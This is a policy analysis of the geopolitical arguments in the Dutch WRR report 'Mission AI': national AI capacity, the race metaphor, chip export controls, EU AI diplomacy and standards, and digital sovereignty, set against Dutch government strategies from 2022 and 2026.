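# Geopolitics in the Dutch report "Mission AI": international competition, digital sovereignty and security

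## How the report judged the positions of the US, China and Europe

The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) is an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament on long-term questions that cut across ministries. It started provisionally in 1972 and became permanent under an act of 1976. The King appoints its members, who are professors. The council sets its own work programme, but the government can also ask it for advice. In 2018 the cabinet asked how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect public values such as privacy, freedom and equality. Thirteen ministers and state secretaries from nine ministries made the request together, according to *WRR geeft overheid en samenleving huiswerk over AI*, an article on the Dutch medical site Oncologie.nu. The economics minister, Blok (2021), dated the request to 11 June 2018 in *Brief van de Minister van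 Economische Zaken en Klimaat*.

The answer took more than three years. Prins, Sheikh and colleagues (2021) presented it, as *Opgave ai*, to Prime Minister Mark Rutte on 5 November 2021. It was the full council's advice, so its views are not Prins's alone. Six people prepared and wrote it: Corien Prins, a professor of law and information technology who chaired the council; Haroon Sheikh and Erik Schrijvers, who coordinated the project; council member Mark Bovens; and project staff members Eline de Jong and Monique Steijns. Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers published an English edition, *Mission AI*, in 2023. They adapted the text for readers abroad but did not update it, so it describes the world of 2021, often with older figures.

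"Mission AI" mainly argues that AI is the same kind of technology as the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer. The council calls these "system technologies", meaning technologies that are used everywhere, keep improving and make other inventions possible. Nobody can list their effects in advance, so the council studied how societies had absorbed the earlier ones and derived five tasks for government. Demystification means replacing inflated hopes and fears about AI with a realistic picture. Contextualization means creating the conditions AI needs to function, from data and chips to trained staff. Engagement means involving the people and organisations AI affects. Regulation means setting rules for the technology and for the data collection and private power that come with it. Positioning means establishing where a country stands relative to others in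 earning power and security.

Two later government documents help in judging what became of the advice on positioning. On 7 October 2022 the Dutch cabinet (2022) sent parliament its reply to each recommendation, the *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI’*. Security Management's *Kabinet presenteert internationale AI-strategie* reported that two ministers and a state secretary sent parliament *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, the government's plan for its international policy on AI, on 3 July 2026.

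### Five measures of national capacity

Before it could advise on the Dutch position, the council had to judge everyone else's. Indices of patents, of companies and of economic value already existed, and in the council's view none of them explained the whole picture. It drew on two writers who had tried to classify what countries can do in AI. Jeffrey Ding is an American political scientist who studies Chinese AI policy. Kai-Fu Lee is a computer scientist and investor who once ran Google's business in China. From their work and other approaches the council arrived at five measures:

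- the quality of fundamental research;
- the availability of data;
- the necessary hardware;
- a private sector that can turn the technology into products;
- a government that helps, whether with investment, clear law or room for experiment.

The council judged the US and China strong on all five. In research it still put the US ahead of China, but with a shrinking lead. By one count of papers at the major AI conferences, the share of authors from American institutions fell from 41% in 2012 to 34% in 2017, while the share from Chinese institutions rose from 10% to 24%. A study of citations between 2012 and 2016 placed China second, and ranked Tsinghua University in Beijing above Stanford. These figures predate the large language models behind most current AI products, and a share of conference authors is a better guide to the size of a research community than to who builds the best systems.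 The council rated the EU ahead of China in fundamental research and comparable with the US.

The US and China had a clearer advantage in data and business. Both had enormous quantities of data, because of their size and relatively lenient laws, and both had technology giants: Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple in the US, and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei in China. Europe had less data because its member states differ from one another and its laws are stricter. The council judged business to be Europe's greatest weakness. Europe had successful companies such as SAP, Spotify and Zalando, but no broad technology platform like those in the US and China, and many of its start-ups depended on American capital or came under American ownership.

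The council called the EU's position on hardware strong. European countries needed specialised American chips, but they could buy as many as they liked because they had friendly relations with the US. China needed the same chips, but the US was making them harder for it to get.

Chinese government support for AI was unmatched. The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 aimed for China to match the leading countries by 2020, be ahead of them in some fields by 2025 and become the main source of new AI worldwide by 2030. The plan also prompted local authorities to create their own plans and funds, and it mentions technical standards 24 times. The EU also had a strategy and had set aside a fifth of its €670 billion pandemic recovery money for digitalisation in general, but total investment in AI remained modest.

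The Netherlands was small by comparison but had a few strengths. The council credited it with excellent fundamental research and education. It had ASML, whose machines chipmakers use to print circuits, and the chipmaker NXP, as well as software-based companies such as TomTom in navigation and Adyen in payments. The government had published a Strategic Action Plan for AI in October 2019. Israel, South Korea and Singapore had become notable players despite their relatively small economies. The council drew on such cases when it advised that a country should choose a speciality, an "AI identity".

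Ding and Lee looked at much the same facts but disagreed about who would lead, and the council declined to choose between them. Ding thought the US was well ahead and would stay there for the foreseeable future, mainly because it controlled the specialised chips on which China relied. Lee thought China would lead because he expected data to matter most once the contest moved from discovery to application, and China had far more data, fewer restraints on its use and a more ambitious government.

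### How the ranking has aged

The order of the US, China and Europe in AI has not changed since the report. In *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, the Dutch government wrote that the US and China surpass Europe in technology, in access to energy, data and computing power, and in capital and talent. It attributed their lead to influential technology companies combined with targeted state support. In late 2026, American companies make the strongest models on general release. The best Chinese models are some months behind them, and European models are further back. Dutch policy is also still framed around the US and China. In November, Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* that the cabinet wants to limit its reliance on foreign powers.

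So far Ding has been closer to right than Lee, though a gap of months is smaller than Ding's account implied. Developers trained large language models mostly on text and code from the open internet, which American companies could collect as easily as Chinese ones. The many records of payments and journeys held by China's consumer platforms mattered less than Lee had supposed. The number of advanced chips they could buy and run set companies apart. However, Lee's forecast concerned the use of AI across an economy, which a ranking of the best models does not test.

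Computing power therefore deserved more weight than it got as one of five equal measures. Better algorithms have also greatly improved AI, but researchers need computing power to find and test them. This most weakens the favourable verdict on European hardware, which rested on companies like ASML and on free access to American chips. Neither gives Europe large computing centres of its own. In its 2026 strategy, the government counts chipmaking machines among Europe's strengths and calls the Dutch chip industry indispensable to the worldwide supply chain, but describes European computing power as limited compared with America's. It also found that Europe invests considerably less than the US and China in its own advanced models, in chips, and in the energy supply and grid capacity that computing centres require. The council's five measures do not include energy.

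The council's diagnosis of European business still largely holds. The government still blames a shortage of venture capital and a fragmented internal market for the failure of European companies to grow, and it calls the Dutch AI sector relatively small. It sees better prospects for Europe in applying AI, and for the Netherlands especially in high-tech farming and food, logistics, chip and machine building, and the life sciences.

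### The case for a race

Many governments describe international competition over AI as a race. The Chinese plan uses the phrase "first-mover advantage", and the American strategy uses "accelerating American leadership in AI". Lee compared the defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol by Google's AlphaGo in 2016 to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, a shock that led a rival government to increase its spending. The council thought the idea of a race was misleading, but it first set out what is right about it.

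Countries compete for people, and Germany's plan to create a hundred AI professorships could draw researchers away from Dutch universities. A country that adopts AI late may also lose income and find the loss hard to reverse, because a company with a lot of useful data can build better algorithms, which attract more users and therefore more data. This "winner-takes-all" effect gives latecomers a reason to hurry. Whole industries can be at stake. German carmakers, for example, will suffer if American companies succeed with self-driving cars.

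The Dutch example is farming. The Netherlands is strong in agriculture and horticulture, and its farms produce data that a company could use to develop good agricultural AI. But the American manufacturer John Deere has access to data on Dutch farming through the machines it sells there, and China is also investing in farm technology. A lead in a sector is therefore both an opportunity and a weakness. The example also shows that a country can fall behind without any contest over the most advanced systems, because a foreign supplier learns more from its farms than its own companies do.

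Sheikh and colleagues also point to historical examples. Germany grew quickly in the late nineteenth century by coordinating science and industry, and public investment in new technology helped to create powerful modern economies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China. They accept that strategic programmes tend to make a country more competitive, but they object to the conclusions that politicians draw from the word "race".

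### Four faults in the metaphor

Several countries can gain from a system technology at the same time, unlike in a race with one winner. Although Lee invoked Sputnik, he thought AI was more like electricity than like the Moon landing. The council built on the electricity comparison by noting that only a few countries can develop nuclear power, which is advanced, risky and very expensive, while many more generate electricity in other ways and practically everyone uses it. It likewise expected the less advanced forms of AI to spread much further than the most advanced and to have a far greater effect. It wanted governments to pay attention to this diffusion, which depends on maintenance staff as much as on inventors, since a country can have the world's best laboratories while much of its population gains little from them.

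The general point still holds, but the nuclear comparison has weakened. Anyone with an internet connection can now use a frontier model, or one close to it, free or for a monthly fee. The most advanced form of AI has become one of the most widespread, so a country cannot leave it to specialists and concentrate on simpler tools. For this reason, the Dutch government has moved some way towards the race view. In its 2026 strategy, it writes that countries and companies that prioritised AI early already have strategic advantages, and it makes secure access to the most advanced models a policy aim. The strategy still uses the term "system technology" in the first line of its summary.

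The metaphor also implies a common finishing line. Everyone could see who reached the Moon first, but "leadership in AI" might refer to research, sales, use in hospitals or many other things. Sheikh and colleagues again draw on the history of electricity. Private commercial interests built the American network, while European governments treated supply as a public service. The US led the world in commercial applications, but European homes were connected sooner and more cheaply, so which side won depends on what one wanted electricity for. This objection has weakened since the leading companies began building general-purpose models, because a lead in those carries over from one field to another. It still has some force, since a good general model does not by itself give a country a well-run hospital or a productive greenhouse.

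Of the four objections, the council considered the one about public values perhaps the most important. People who believe they are in a race tend to treat privacy law and limits on surveillance as a handicap, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that racing could come at the expense of caution and safety. The council answered that protection can help a technology succeed. Early safety measures made people trust cars and use them more, although critics had feared higher prices and less innovation. The European Commission makes the same case for its "ethical" approach to AI. The council agreed, but found the EU a little too eager to present itself as the world's ethical leader. Japan, Canada, Singapore and Australia had also drawn up ethical guidelines, as had China with the Beijing Principles of 2019.

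The example of cars is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and no stronger evidence has appeared since. The government's 2026 strategy names South Korea's AI Basic Act and a Brazilian bill as cases where legislators used the EU's AI Act as a reference, but European AI companies have not gained a visible commercial lead from this. The strategy explains Europe's lag in terms of capital, scale and investment, so it does not support the opposite view that the rules hold Europe back. The evidence better supports a modest version of the council's claim, that protecting rights need not ruin competitiveness, than the Commission's hope that trust will become a selling point.

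### Keeping technology at home: the case of chips

The last fault is the belief that a leading country can keep a technology within its borders. The council used historical examples most heavily here. Swiss, Belgian, German and American inventors all contributed to the internal combustion engine. Britain largely developed the steam engine, but the American George Henry Corliss built a better one that took over the British market. When Britain and then the US tried to dominate wireless telegraphy, France and Germany built their own stations.

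From the 1970s the US government restricted exports of all but weak encryption products, which handicapped American sellers until it dropped the controls around 2000. In the 1990s Congress tightened exports of satellite technology because it feared China. The American share of the market for satellite components fell from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999, as German and Canadian companies looked for other suppliers. But by the book's dating, the strict export law passed in 1999, the last year of these figures, so most of the decline must have had other or earlier causes.

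From this record, the council thought it quite possible that US efforts to restrict chip sales would only strengthen China's resolve to build its own chip industry. The US was already stopping companies such as Intel from selling advanced products to China and pressing European companies to hold back too. The council also saw that European countries would have to take sides.

In October 2022 the US banned the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. In 2023 the Dutch government began to require export licences for more of ASML's machines. That same year Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made without the newest Western equipment. In 2024 China set up a third state chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged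 the country's technology companies from buying the weakened chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules.

It is harder to say how much of this the restrictions caused. Beijing had already made domestic chip production a goal in its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, and would probably have spent heavily on it anyway. The bans added demand, because Chinese AI companies that would have preferred Nvidia's products now had a reason to buy Huawei's and help improve them.

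The bans also did some of what Washington intended. Chinese developers have had to work with fewer and weaker chips than their American competitors. In January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek came close to the best American systems with R1, a model built using less powerful chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek's success supports the council's view that know-how crosses borders, especially since the company let anyone download the model. But governments can withhold advanced chips for much longer than know-how. A satellite maker in the 1990s could find a different supplier within a few years, whereas only a handful of companies can produce the leading AI chips, and they depend on machines that only ASML can make.

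## Co-operation within Europe: the advice on AI diplomacy

The WRR proposed a move "from nation to network" after rejecting the idea of a race. It argued that no country can keep AI to itself and that small countries in particular depend on open co-operation. The move has an economic side and a security side. On the economic side, the WRR advised the government in recommendation 9 to make the Netherlands more competitive through "AI diplomacy", a single foreign policy covering all its AI partnerships, chiefly within the EU. It warned against falling behind neighbours that were investing heavily, but expected the Netherlands to achieve more by working with others than by trying to match them alone.

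A country also needs something to offer its partners. The council noticed that many governments apply AI where their economies are already strong. Germany's strategy concentrates on heavy industry, and Japan's includes mobility because of its carmakers. France chose health partly because its centralised state had built up large medical databases that many other countries lack. In recommendation 3, the council asked the Dutch government to explicitly choose its own speciality, or "AI identity".

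It named five areas in which AI diplomacy could work: fundamental research, commercial projects, regulation, ethical guidelines and standards.

### Research and commercial projects

The council considered research partnerships the clearest form of co-operation, because a country that hosts an international group directly strengthens its own research and may gain spin-offs for its companies. It pointed to two European networks, CLAIRE and ELLIS. Three professors from the Netherlands, Germany and Norway founded CLAIRE, and more than 550 AI experts signed its vision document. They wanted a chain of regional centres around one central institute with the best available equipment, a "CERN for AI". CERN is the laboratory near Geneva where European countries pooled their money and became leaders in particle physics. CLAIRE set up its head office in The Hague in 2020. ELLIS, which concentrates on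 machine learning, did not plan a single site. It had 34 units in 14 countries when the council wrote, some of them inside existing institutes.

ELLIS, the looser network, has done better than CLAIRE. *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World* (Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes, 2026), a paper for the Dutch foreign-policy institute Clingendael, credits the ELLIS units in Delft and Amsterdam with driving research and developing talent. CLAIRE changed its name to CAIRNE in 2023 and continues as an association, but nobody has built its planned central institute. The European Commission also used the CERN comparison for RAISE, a pilot scheme it launched in November 2025 to share computing power, data and funding among scientists at existing institutions.

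The council advised studying the conditions under which collaborations like CERN succeed. One of these conditions is that no company competes with CERN to find new particles. AI does not meet it, because companies with far more money than any university build the leading models. A shared European laboratory could train people and give them computers to work on, but it would be unlikely to lead its field as CERN does.

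The main commercial example was Gaia-X, a project for cloud services and data sharing that began in Germany in 2019. France joined, then other countries including the Netherlands, and in September 2020 22 organisations, including Bosch, Siemens, Orange and Atos, signed its founding papers. They planned common rules and technology that would let customers avoid being tied to one supplier and keep European data under European control. They intended more to help smaller European suppliers compete than to build a rival to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The Netherlands would gain influence over the rules through a national hub, and Dutch companies would gain business. Some critics thought such projects unworkable, but the council replied that European countries had together created the aircraft maker Airbus and the satellite navigation system Galileo from a weak starting position.

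Gaia-X has produced rules, labels and software for exchanging data. Carmakers and their suppliers used its principles to build Catena-X, a data network that started operating in 2023. But the project has not noticeably weakened the American cloud companies, several of which joined it as members. The French cloud company Scaleway left in 2021 because it was unhappy with their influence.

Airbus and Galileo were poor precedents for a project like Gaia-X. In both cases governments put large sums into one specific product, and the EU owns Galileo. Gaia-X had no product, and no government had promised to buy one. The success of Airbus and Galileo is better evidence for expensive joint construction than for joint rule-making.

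### Regulation and ethical guidelines

The council thought the EU could add most value in regulation. Foreign companies that sell in Europe have to follow European rules, and they often find it cheaper to sell one version of a product everywhere than to make two. Other governments may then copy the rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. The council gave the example of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Several countries and American states had adopted its principles, and it had influenced even Chinese policy on personal data. European companies benefit indirectly, since they have already adapted to rules that their competitors face later. Critics replied that the GDPR handicapped European companies that needed personal data to innovate.

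In 2022 the Dutch cabinet applied this reasoning to the EU's AI Act, then a draft. It expected the law to influence other countries and to create opportunities for Dutch and European companies that make high-quality, "human-centred" AI. *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* repeats the argument and calls Europe a first mover. It adds that the influence of European rules abroad also depends on effective enforcement and on Europe's own ability to develop technology.

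Delayed enforcement has weakened the first-mover claim. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and its obligations for makers of general-purpose models that August. The most demanding part, the requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, was due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone it to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Meanwhile South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, though with a grace period for fines. The EU can therefore claim to have written its rules first, but not that its companies have had the years of practice in following them that were supposed to give them a commercial advantage.

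The council was vaguest about how ethical guidelines would make a country more competitive. It listed the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in May 2019 and the G20 endorsed a month later. It also mentioned work at UNESCO and at the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, and advised countries to take a more active part. The best argument for doing so is that guidelines tend to become binding, so a country that helps write them may be shaping later law. The Council of Europe's committee did preparatory work for a binding treaty on AI and human rights, adopted in 2024, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. The Dutch government plans to use its chairmanship of the Council of Europe in 2027 to win more countries over to this approach.

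### Standards

The council gave standards the most attention because it thought the debate on AI had neglected them. A technical standard is an agreed description of how a product should work or be tested, so that equipment from different makers fits together. If a company's own method becomes the standard, the company can keep selling its existing products while its rivals redesign theirs. The council called this, too, a first-mover advantage. The advantage tends to last because switching is costly for customers who have built their systems around the standard.

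In Europe, governments license private bodies to make standards, and experts from companies do much of the work. The Dutch body for general standards is NEN. It belongs to CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, which the council places under ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Electrical engineering has a separate hierarchy, which in Germany runs from DKE through the European committee CENELEC to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). International agreements give priority to the highest level, and the lower bodies fill in the detail. A Dutch company can take a proposal to NEN and, if others agree, it can become a European and then a worldwide standard. NEN also has its own seat in ISO, so the Netherlands can take part there without going through CEN. In the US, by contrast, several bodies often compete in the same field, and the council thought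 this made American standards less influential abroad.

Most international work on AI standards takes place in a joint committee of ISO and the IEC, in the engineers' association IEEE and in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. China had deliberately sought influence in these bodies. Chinese officials had held senior posts at ISO, the IEC and the ITU, and China's share of seats on committees and working groups was growing, although many countries still had more representatives. Standards were also an explicit part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. The US sought influence too, and the two countries had fought over the leadership of the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. The council called this the "geopolitization" of standards and thought it put Europe's businesslike, expert-led method under pressure.

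The council's most concrete example concerned surveillance. ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom had proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and monitoring. Emerging economies in Africa, Asia and Latin America often adopt ITU standards, so a successful proposal could open large markets. The Chinese proposals exactly matched the design of ZTE's Smart Street 2.0 lights, which means ZTE would have a product ready to install in any city that followed the standard.

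The case shows clearly what the companies wanted, but it is weaker evidence that they succeeded. The council did not say how many of the proposals the ITU accepted, and ITU standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into its own law. The council also gave little detail in its advice, which was that Europe should be very alert and work with countries that share its values.

The AI Act has since made standards more important within Europe. A company that follows the European standards written for the Act is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so committees at CEN and CENELEC decide much of what the law requires in practice. In 2022 the Dutch cabinet wanted civil society organisations and research institutes to take part in standard-setting so that a small group of companies would not have too much influence, and it promised a more strategic approach to international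 standards. In its 2026 strategy the government was still exploring how the Netherlands could play "a more active and more strategic role", but it named two initiatives, a training programme on AI standards and an international network that links governments with standards bodies.

### Five actions, and partners outside the EU

The council translated recommendation 9 into five actions for the government:

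- identify suitable fields and forums for co-operation;
- look for ways to strengthen the Dutch position in each of them as part of the AI identity;
- involve standards bodies, prominent academics and other national and international players in making policy;
- set specific goals for each field and connect the fields, for example by linking fundamental research to European projects for applying AI;
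- watch for regulatory proposals from other countries that could harm Dutch interests.

The council considered the EU the right forum for most AI diplomacy, if only because the EU makes many of the rules. It favoured working with countries outside the EU in specific cases, when a like-minded country was a pioneer on the issue, and named Canada, South Korea and Singapore. (The English text also lists France, presumably by mistake.) The council preferred broad coalitions to fixed blocs on digital questions generally.

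### The government's answers in 2022 and 2026

In its 2022 reply, the cabinet agreed that the Netherlands should co-operate with other countries on AI, mainly through the EU. It named Germany, France and Belgium as priority partners in Europe, and the US and Singapore as countries with which to exchange more knowledge. Much of what it listed was trade promotion, such as an AI seminar in Silicon Valley that more than 100 Dutch companies attended in September 2022 during a visit by Queen Máxima. The cabinet agreed that an integrated strategy would require permanent coordination between ministries, but said only that it was exploring how to strengthen this.

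The Dutch cabinet declined to choose domains for an AI identity. Since AI affects so many sectors, it preferred to fund knowledge that all of them could use, such as methods for sharing data, and it regarded AI as a means to goals within each sector. It kept the phrase "Dutch AI identity" but put a value at its core, human-centred AI, meaning systems that are transparent, explainable and free of discrimination.

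This caution had some merit, because ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks later and spread through offices, schools and hospitals, regardless of which sectors anyone had chosen. But the cabinet's version was a weak basis for diplomacy. Most European governments also say they want human-centred AI, so a foreign partner cannot learn from the phrase what the Dutch can do better than others.

By July 2026 the government had shifted to promoting exports and investment in particular industries through its international strategy. These include water technology and defence, as well as sectors the strategy lists as strong in Europe and the Netherlands, such as farming and logistics. This focus brings the strategy closer to "Mission AI" than the 2022 reply was. In the strategy, the government also describes AI as a system technology and wants to concentrate its "AI diplomacy" on a limited number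 of coalitions. The cabinet had already used both terms in 2022.

The documents point to other origins for the strategy, though. Heijmans and colleagues mention that in 2024 parliament demanded an international strategy to limit the dangers of disruptive autonomous systems. In June 2025 the Advisory Council on International Affairs published its own report on AI and power. In its reply to advice on AI in the 2025–26 parliamentary session, the Dutch government announced that an international AI strategy was in development and would make its efforts more coherent. The finished strategy refers to the Advisory Council's report twice and never to "Mission AI". The shared vocabulary may reflect the WRR's influence on how officials think about AI, but it does not prove that influence.

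The strategy's list of sectors does not amount to an AI identity either. The council asked for a choice, which would leave some sectors out, but high-tech manufacturing, food, water, logistics, health and defence together cover much of what the Netherlands is known for. The strategy also falls short of the specific goals in the council's fourth action. Its action lines commit the government to promote, strengthen and explore, with no budget or measurable targets, although parliament will receive a progress report every two years.

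### What the Clingendael researchers found missing

Two Clingendael papers from spring 2026, written for the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, show how much remained to be worked out shortly before the strategy came out. In the March paper, Heijmans and colleagues reviewed recent Dutch plans for AI and the wider economy. The plans all described foreign policy as important, but they dealt overwhelmingly with domestic policy and gave little detail about international policy.

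They proposed that a country first identify its technological niches, then select partner countries, find out what those countries need, compare the offers of competitors such as the US and China, match supply with demand, and keep revising the result. When they applied earlier Clingendael research to Indonesia, South Africa, India, Kenya, Egypt and Vietnam, two Dutch specialities, farm technology and cybersecurity, were in demand in all six countries. This approach answers the question of AI identity more usefully than either government document because it starts from what others would buy. It is still a first exploration, and demand for Dutch farm technology does not yet mean demand for Dutch AI.

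The researchers also argued that specialising would help Europe compete. If all member states promote their own companies in every sector, the combined European offer will probably not be good enough to compete with the American and Chinese ones. They suggested that the Netherlands work with Germany on robotics, for example, and with Estonia on digital public services. The council had presented AI identity mainly as a way for one country to strengthen its position, but the researchers also saw it as a condition for useful co-operation within the EU.

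In April, *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026) compared the strategies of the UK, Denmark, France and Singapore. Singapore came closest to a model for the Netherlands. It accepts its small size and concentrates on manufacturing, financial services, transport and logistics, and biomedical sciences, while also working for international agreement on AI safety. The researchers warned against simply copying it and noted that most of the policies were too new to evaluate. Their main criticism of the Netherlands was that it still had to create a government-wide structure to carry out a comprehensive AI strategy. The cabinet had described much the same need in 2022.

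The July strategy only partly addresses these criticisms. It promises better-trained diplomats and calls central coordination a precondition for success, but it leaves each ministry responsible for its own field and does not specify who will coordinate them. It calls for partnerships with countries in key positions in the supply chain and with like-minded "middle powers", but does not name any.

### The council's later reports

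The 2021 advice assumed that like-minded countries were easy to identify and that trade with them was mostly safe. The WRR itself gave up much of that assumption in *The Netherlands in a Fragmenting World Order*, which it presented to the government on 1 July 2024. It argued that the Netherlands could no longer count on favourable international relations, and that security, prosperity and values, the three interests by which it judged foreign policy, would conflict more often. A profitable partnership might now carry a security risk, which makes an integrated AI diplomacy harder to design and also more necessary.

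In 2022 the cabinet listed the US first among like-minded countries outside the EU. In its reply to the 2024 report, the Dutch government still hoped for a constructive relationship with the US, but observed that the new American administration based its actions more on power than on treaties or free trade. The 2026 strategy is even more guarded, and aims to stay connected to the leading AI countries "where possible and desirable".

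On 27 August 2026 the council published a report on geoeconomics, the use of trade and technology as instruments of power. Its tone on competition differs sharply from that of 2021. The WRR's *Geoeconomics requires rebalancing trade and boosting innovation* (2026) says that policy debates focus on the global innovation race "with good reason". The WRR's *Europe in the Era of Geoeconomics* says that countries and their innovation systems are in such a race, as well as companies, and that China has overtaken the US in several technologies. Corien Prins led the council throughout, so a new chair does not explain the shift. She will leave in January 2027 after ten years, according to Rijksoverheid's *Benoeming nieuwe voorzitter WRR* (2026).

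The two positions are partly compatible. In 2021 the council was writing about the spread of one technology, from which many countries can gain at once, and in 2026 about industries and supply chains, where one country's dependence gives another power. But the council had previously warned that talk of a race could lead governments to treat civic values as an obstacle. It is now concerned that Europe may sacrifice privacy, working conditions and climate policy, and spend vast sums, without reducing its dependence unless it also corrects its trade imbalance with China. According to the council, Chinese products are often more than 30% cheaper than European ones, a gap that innovation policy alone cannot close.

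The council still recommends co-operation within Europe, but in a more demanding form. According to *Free market has become geopolitical, and Europe is falling behind* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+, the council wants governments to set ambitious objectives, let several companies compete and continue funding only those that succeed. The council suggested that the Netherlands initiate a European innovation agency modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency that backs risky projects. If the member states cannot all agree, smaller coalitions of frontrunners could start without the rest. This approach is closer to the early Airbus, which a few governments started in order to build a specific aircraft, than to the broad networks the council recommended in 2021.

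## Dependence on large technology companies and digital sovereignty

Partnerships abroad help a country less if it cannot choose its own technology. In *Regulation*, chapter 8 of "Mission AI", the council argued that the Dutch public sector was losing this freedom to a handful of mostly American companies. Its main remedies are in recommendation 8, under the task of regulation, with others in the two recommendations on positioning.

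### How a few companies gained power over AI

The council called AI a "civil technology" because businesses had developed most of it, while governments and independent researchers had played a smaller part. AI also needs large amounts of data, so the companies that already dominated online data collection started with an advantage. They also became the largest investors in AI.

That advantage tends to grow because of the winner-takes-all effect of data. A leading company can also keep customers by making its services incompatible with those of rivals or by selling them only as a package. The council expected the same to happen with AI. Customers would have plenty of choice at first, but later could use a company's AI only if they also stored their data with it. Large companies could also buy potential rivals. Over roughly a decade, Apple bought twenty AI companies, Google fourteen and Microsoft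 ten. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives described a "kill zone" around the biggest technology companies that competitors had to avoid to survive.

The council wanted governments to step in before these positions became difficult to change. It drew on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that governments can easily steer a new technology but do not yet know what it will do, and that by the time they know, changing it has become expensive. Eventually one design wins and people stop discussing the alternatives, which the council called "closure". The winning design need not be the best, as when VHS beat technically better video systems through price and support.

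The council also expected that governments would eventually break up the monopolies or force them to open their infrastructure to others, as had happened with earlier system technologies. AT&T, once the world's largest company, became eight smaller ones. The council also listed Microsoft as a precedent, but in 2001 an American appeals court overturned the order to split that company. In 2025, a judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised internet search refused to make it sell its Chrome browser and instead ordered it to share some data with competitors. Governments therefore look more likely to force companies to open their infrastructure than to break them up, though both processes are slow.

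### From competition to sovereignty

Competition authorities mostly ask whether customers pay too much and whether they could switch to another supplier. The council thought this focus on price was poorly suited to technology companies, since they give many services away. It was also concerned that a ministry, school or hospital that depends on one supplier may lose control over how it does its public work, a problem that competition law does not cover.

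The Dutch government distrusted Microsoft's promises on privacy, but found that switching to Google would also bring serious privacy risks. Two Dutch universities learned that Google claimed sole control over their metadata (records of who used its services, when and how) and could change the terms for these data without asking them. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that software suppliers often made the design decisions for AI systems in local government, and so determined how municipalities interpreted national rules.

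Dependence on large cloud suppliers was a question of sovereignty as well as competition because the leading suppliers were American. Amazon, Microsoft and Google led the Dutch cloud market, with the Dutch telecoms company KPN in fourth place. Dutch universities relied on American clouds far more than German or French universities did. If a court split Amazon's cloud business in two, a Dutch ministry would have one more supplier, but both companies would still have to obey the American government.

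Customers still have some bargaining power. In July 2021 the organisations that buy technology for Dutch schools and universities jointly negotiated better privacy terms with Google. They gained more control over their data but still depended on Google for the service.

### What the council recommended

In recommendation 8, the council advised the government to use legislation to steer three developments: surveillance and data collection, the unequal relationship between public and private interests, and the concentration of power. It proposed five actions:

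- secure government control over core digital facilities, building them in-house if necessary, in public sectors such as health care and education and in the areas chosen for the AI identity;
- use public procurement on a much larger scale to protect civic values, without favouring the major technology companies;
- speed up the reform of competition law, especially where it affects data and AI companies;
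- contribute actively to European rules for AI and the wider digital environment;
- review surveillance policy, because AI is the next stage of surveillance technology.

The council also discussed publicly funded alternatives, such as European cloud services and AI centres. It suggested the Netherlands could consider a "digital utility" for AI, a public service like those some governments were setting up for electronic identification.

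Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of the EU, to keep control of the digital systems and data it relies on. In recommendation 10, the council advised the Netherlands to strengthen digital sovereignty through the EU. In recommendation 9, it advised European countries to consider protecting key companies from friendly or hostile takeovers and from unjustified fines and sanctions by trading partners. It noted that the US-China trade conflict was already affecting ASML and NXP.

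The European rules are now in force but only partly cover AI. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets extra obligations for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses need to reach customers. Gatekeepers have had to comply since March 2024, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. The Netherlands, France and Germany had also wanted an EU regulator to review every takeover by a gatekeeper, a proposal the council called a good first step. The final law only requires gatekeepers to inform the Commission of their takeovers. The Commission did not begin investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers until November 2025.

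### An illustration: a hospital's AI service

A hypothetical example shows what the actions could achieve. A Dutch hospital pays a software company for an application that listens to consultations and drafts notes for the patient's file. The application uses an American language model, which runs on an American company's cloud and on Nvidia chips. The cost figures below are rough.

None of the council's actions would end the hospital's dependence on American chips soon. Public funding could help create a European competitor to Nvidia, but this would take many billions of euros and probably a decade, and it might still fail. This dependence is also the least urgent of the four. Chips already in a data centre keep working if the US stops exports, so the hospital would notice a ban slowly, through higher prices and delayed expansion.

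A cloud provider can cut off a customer much faster. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can also demand data that an American provider controls, even on servers in the Netherlands. The council's first action, government control of core facilities, would mean moving the service to a public cloud for the health sector. Better procurement could at least bring in a European provider. The hospital would pay to move its data and software, run two systems side by side for a time and hire scarce specialists. It would also lose some convenient tools. The EU's Data Act lowers part of the bill by requiring cloud companies to help customers switch and banning switching fees from January 2027.

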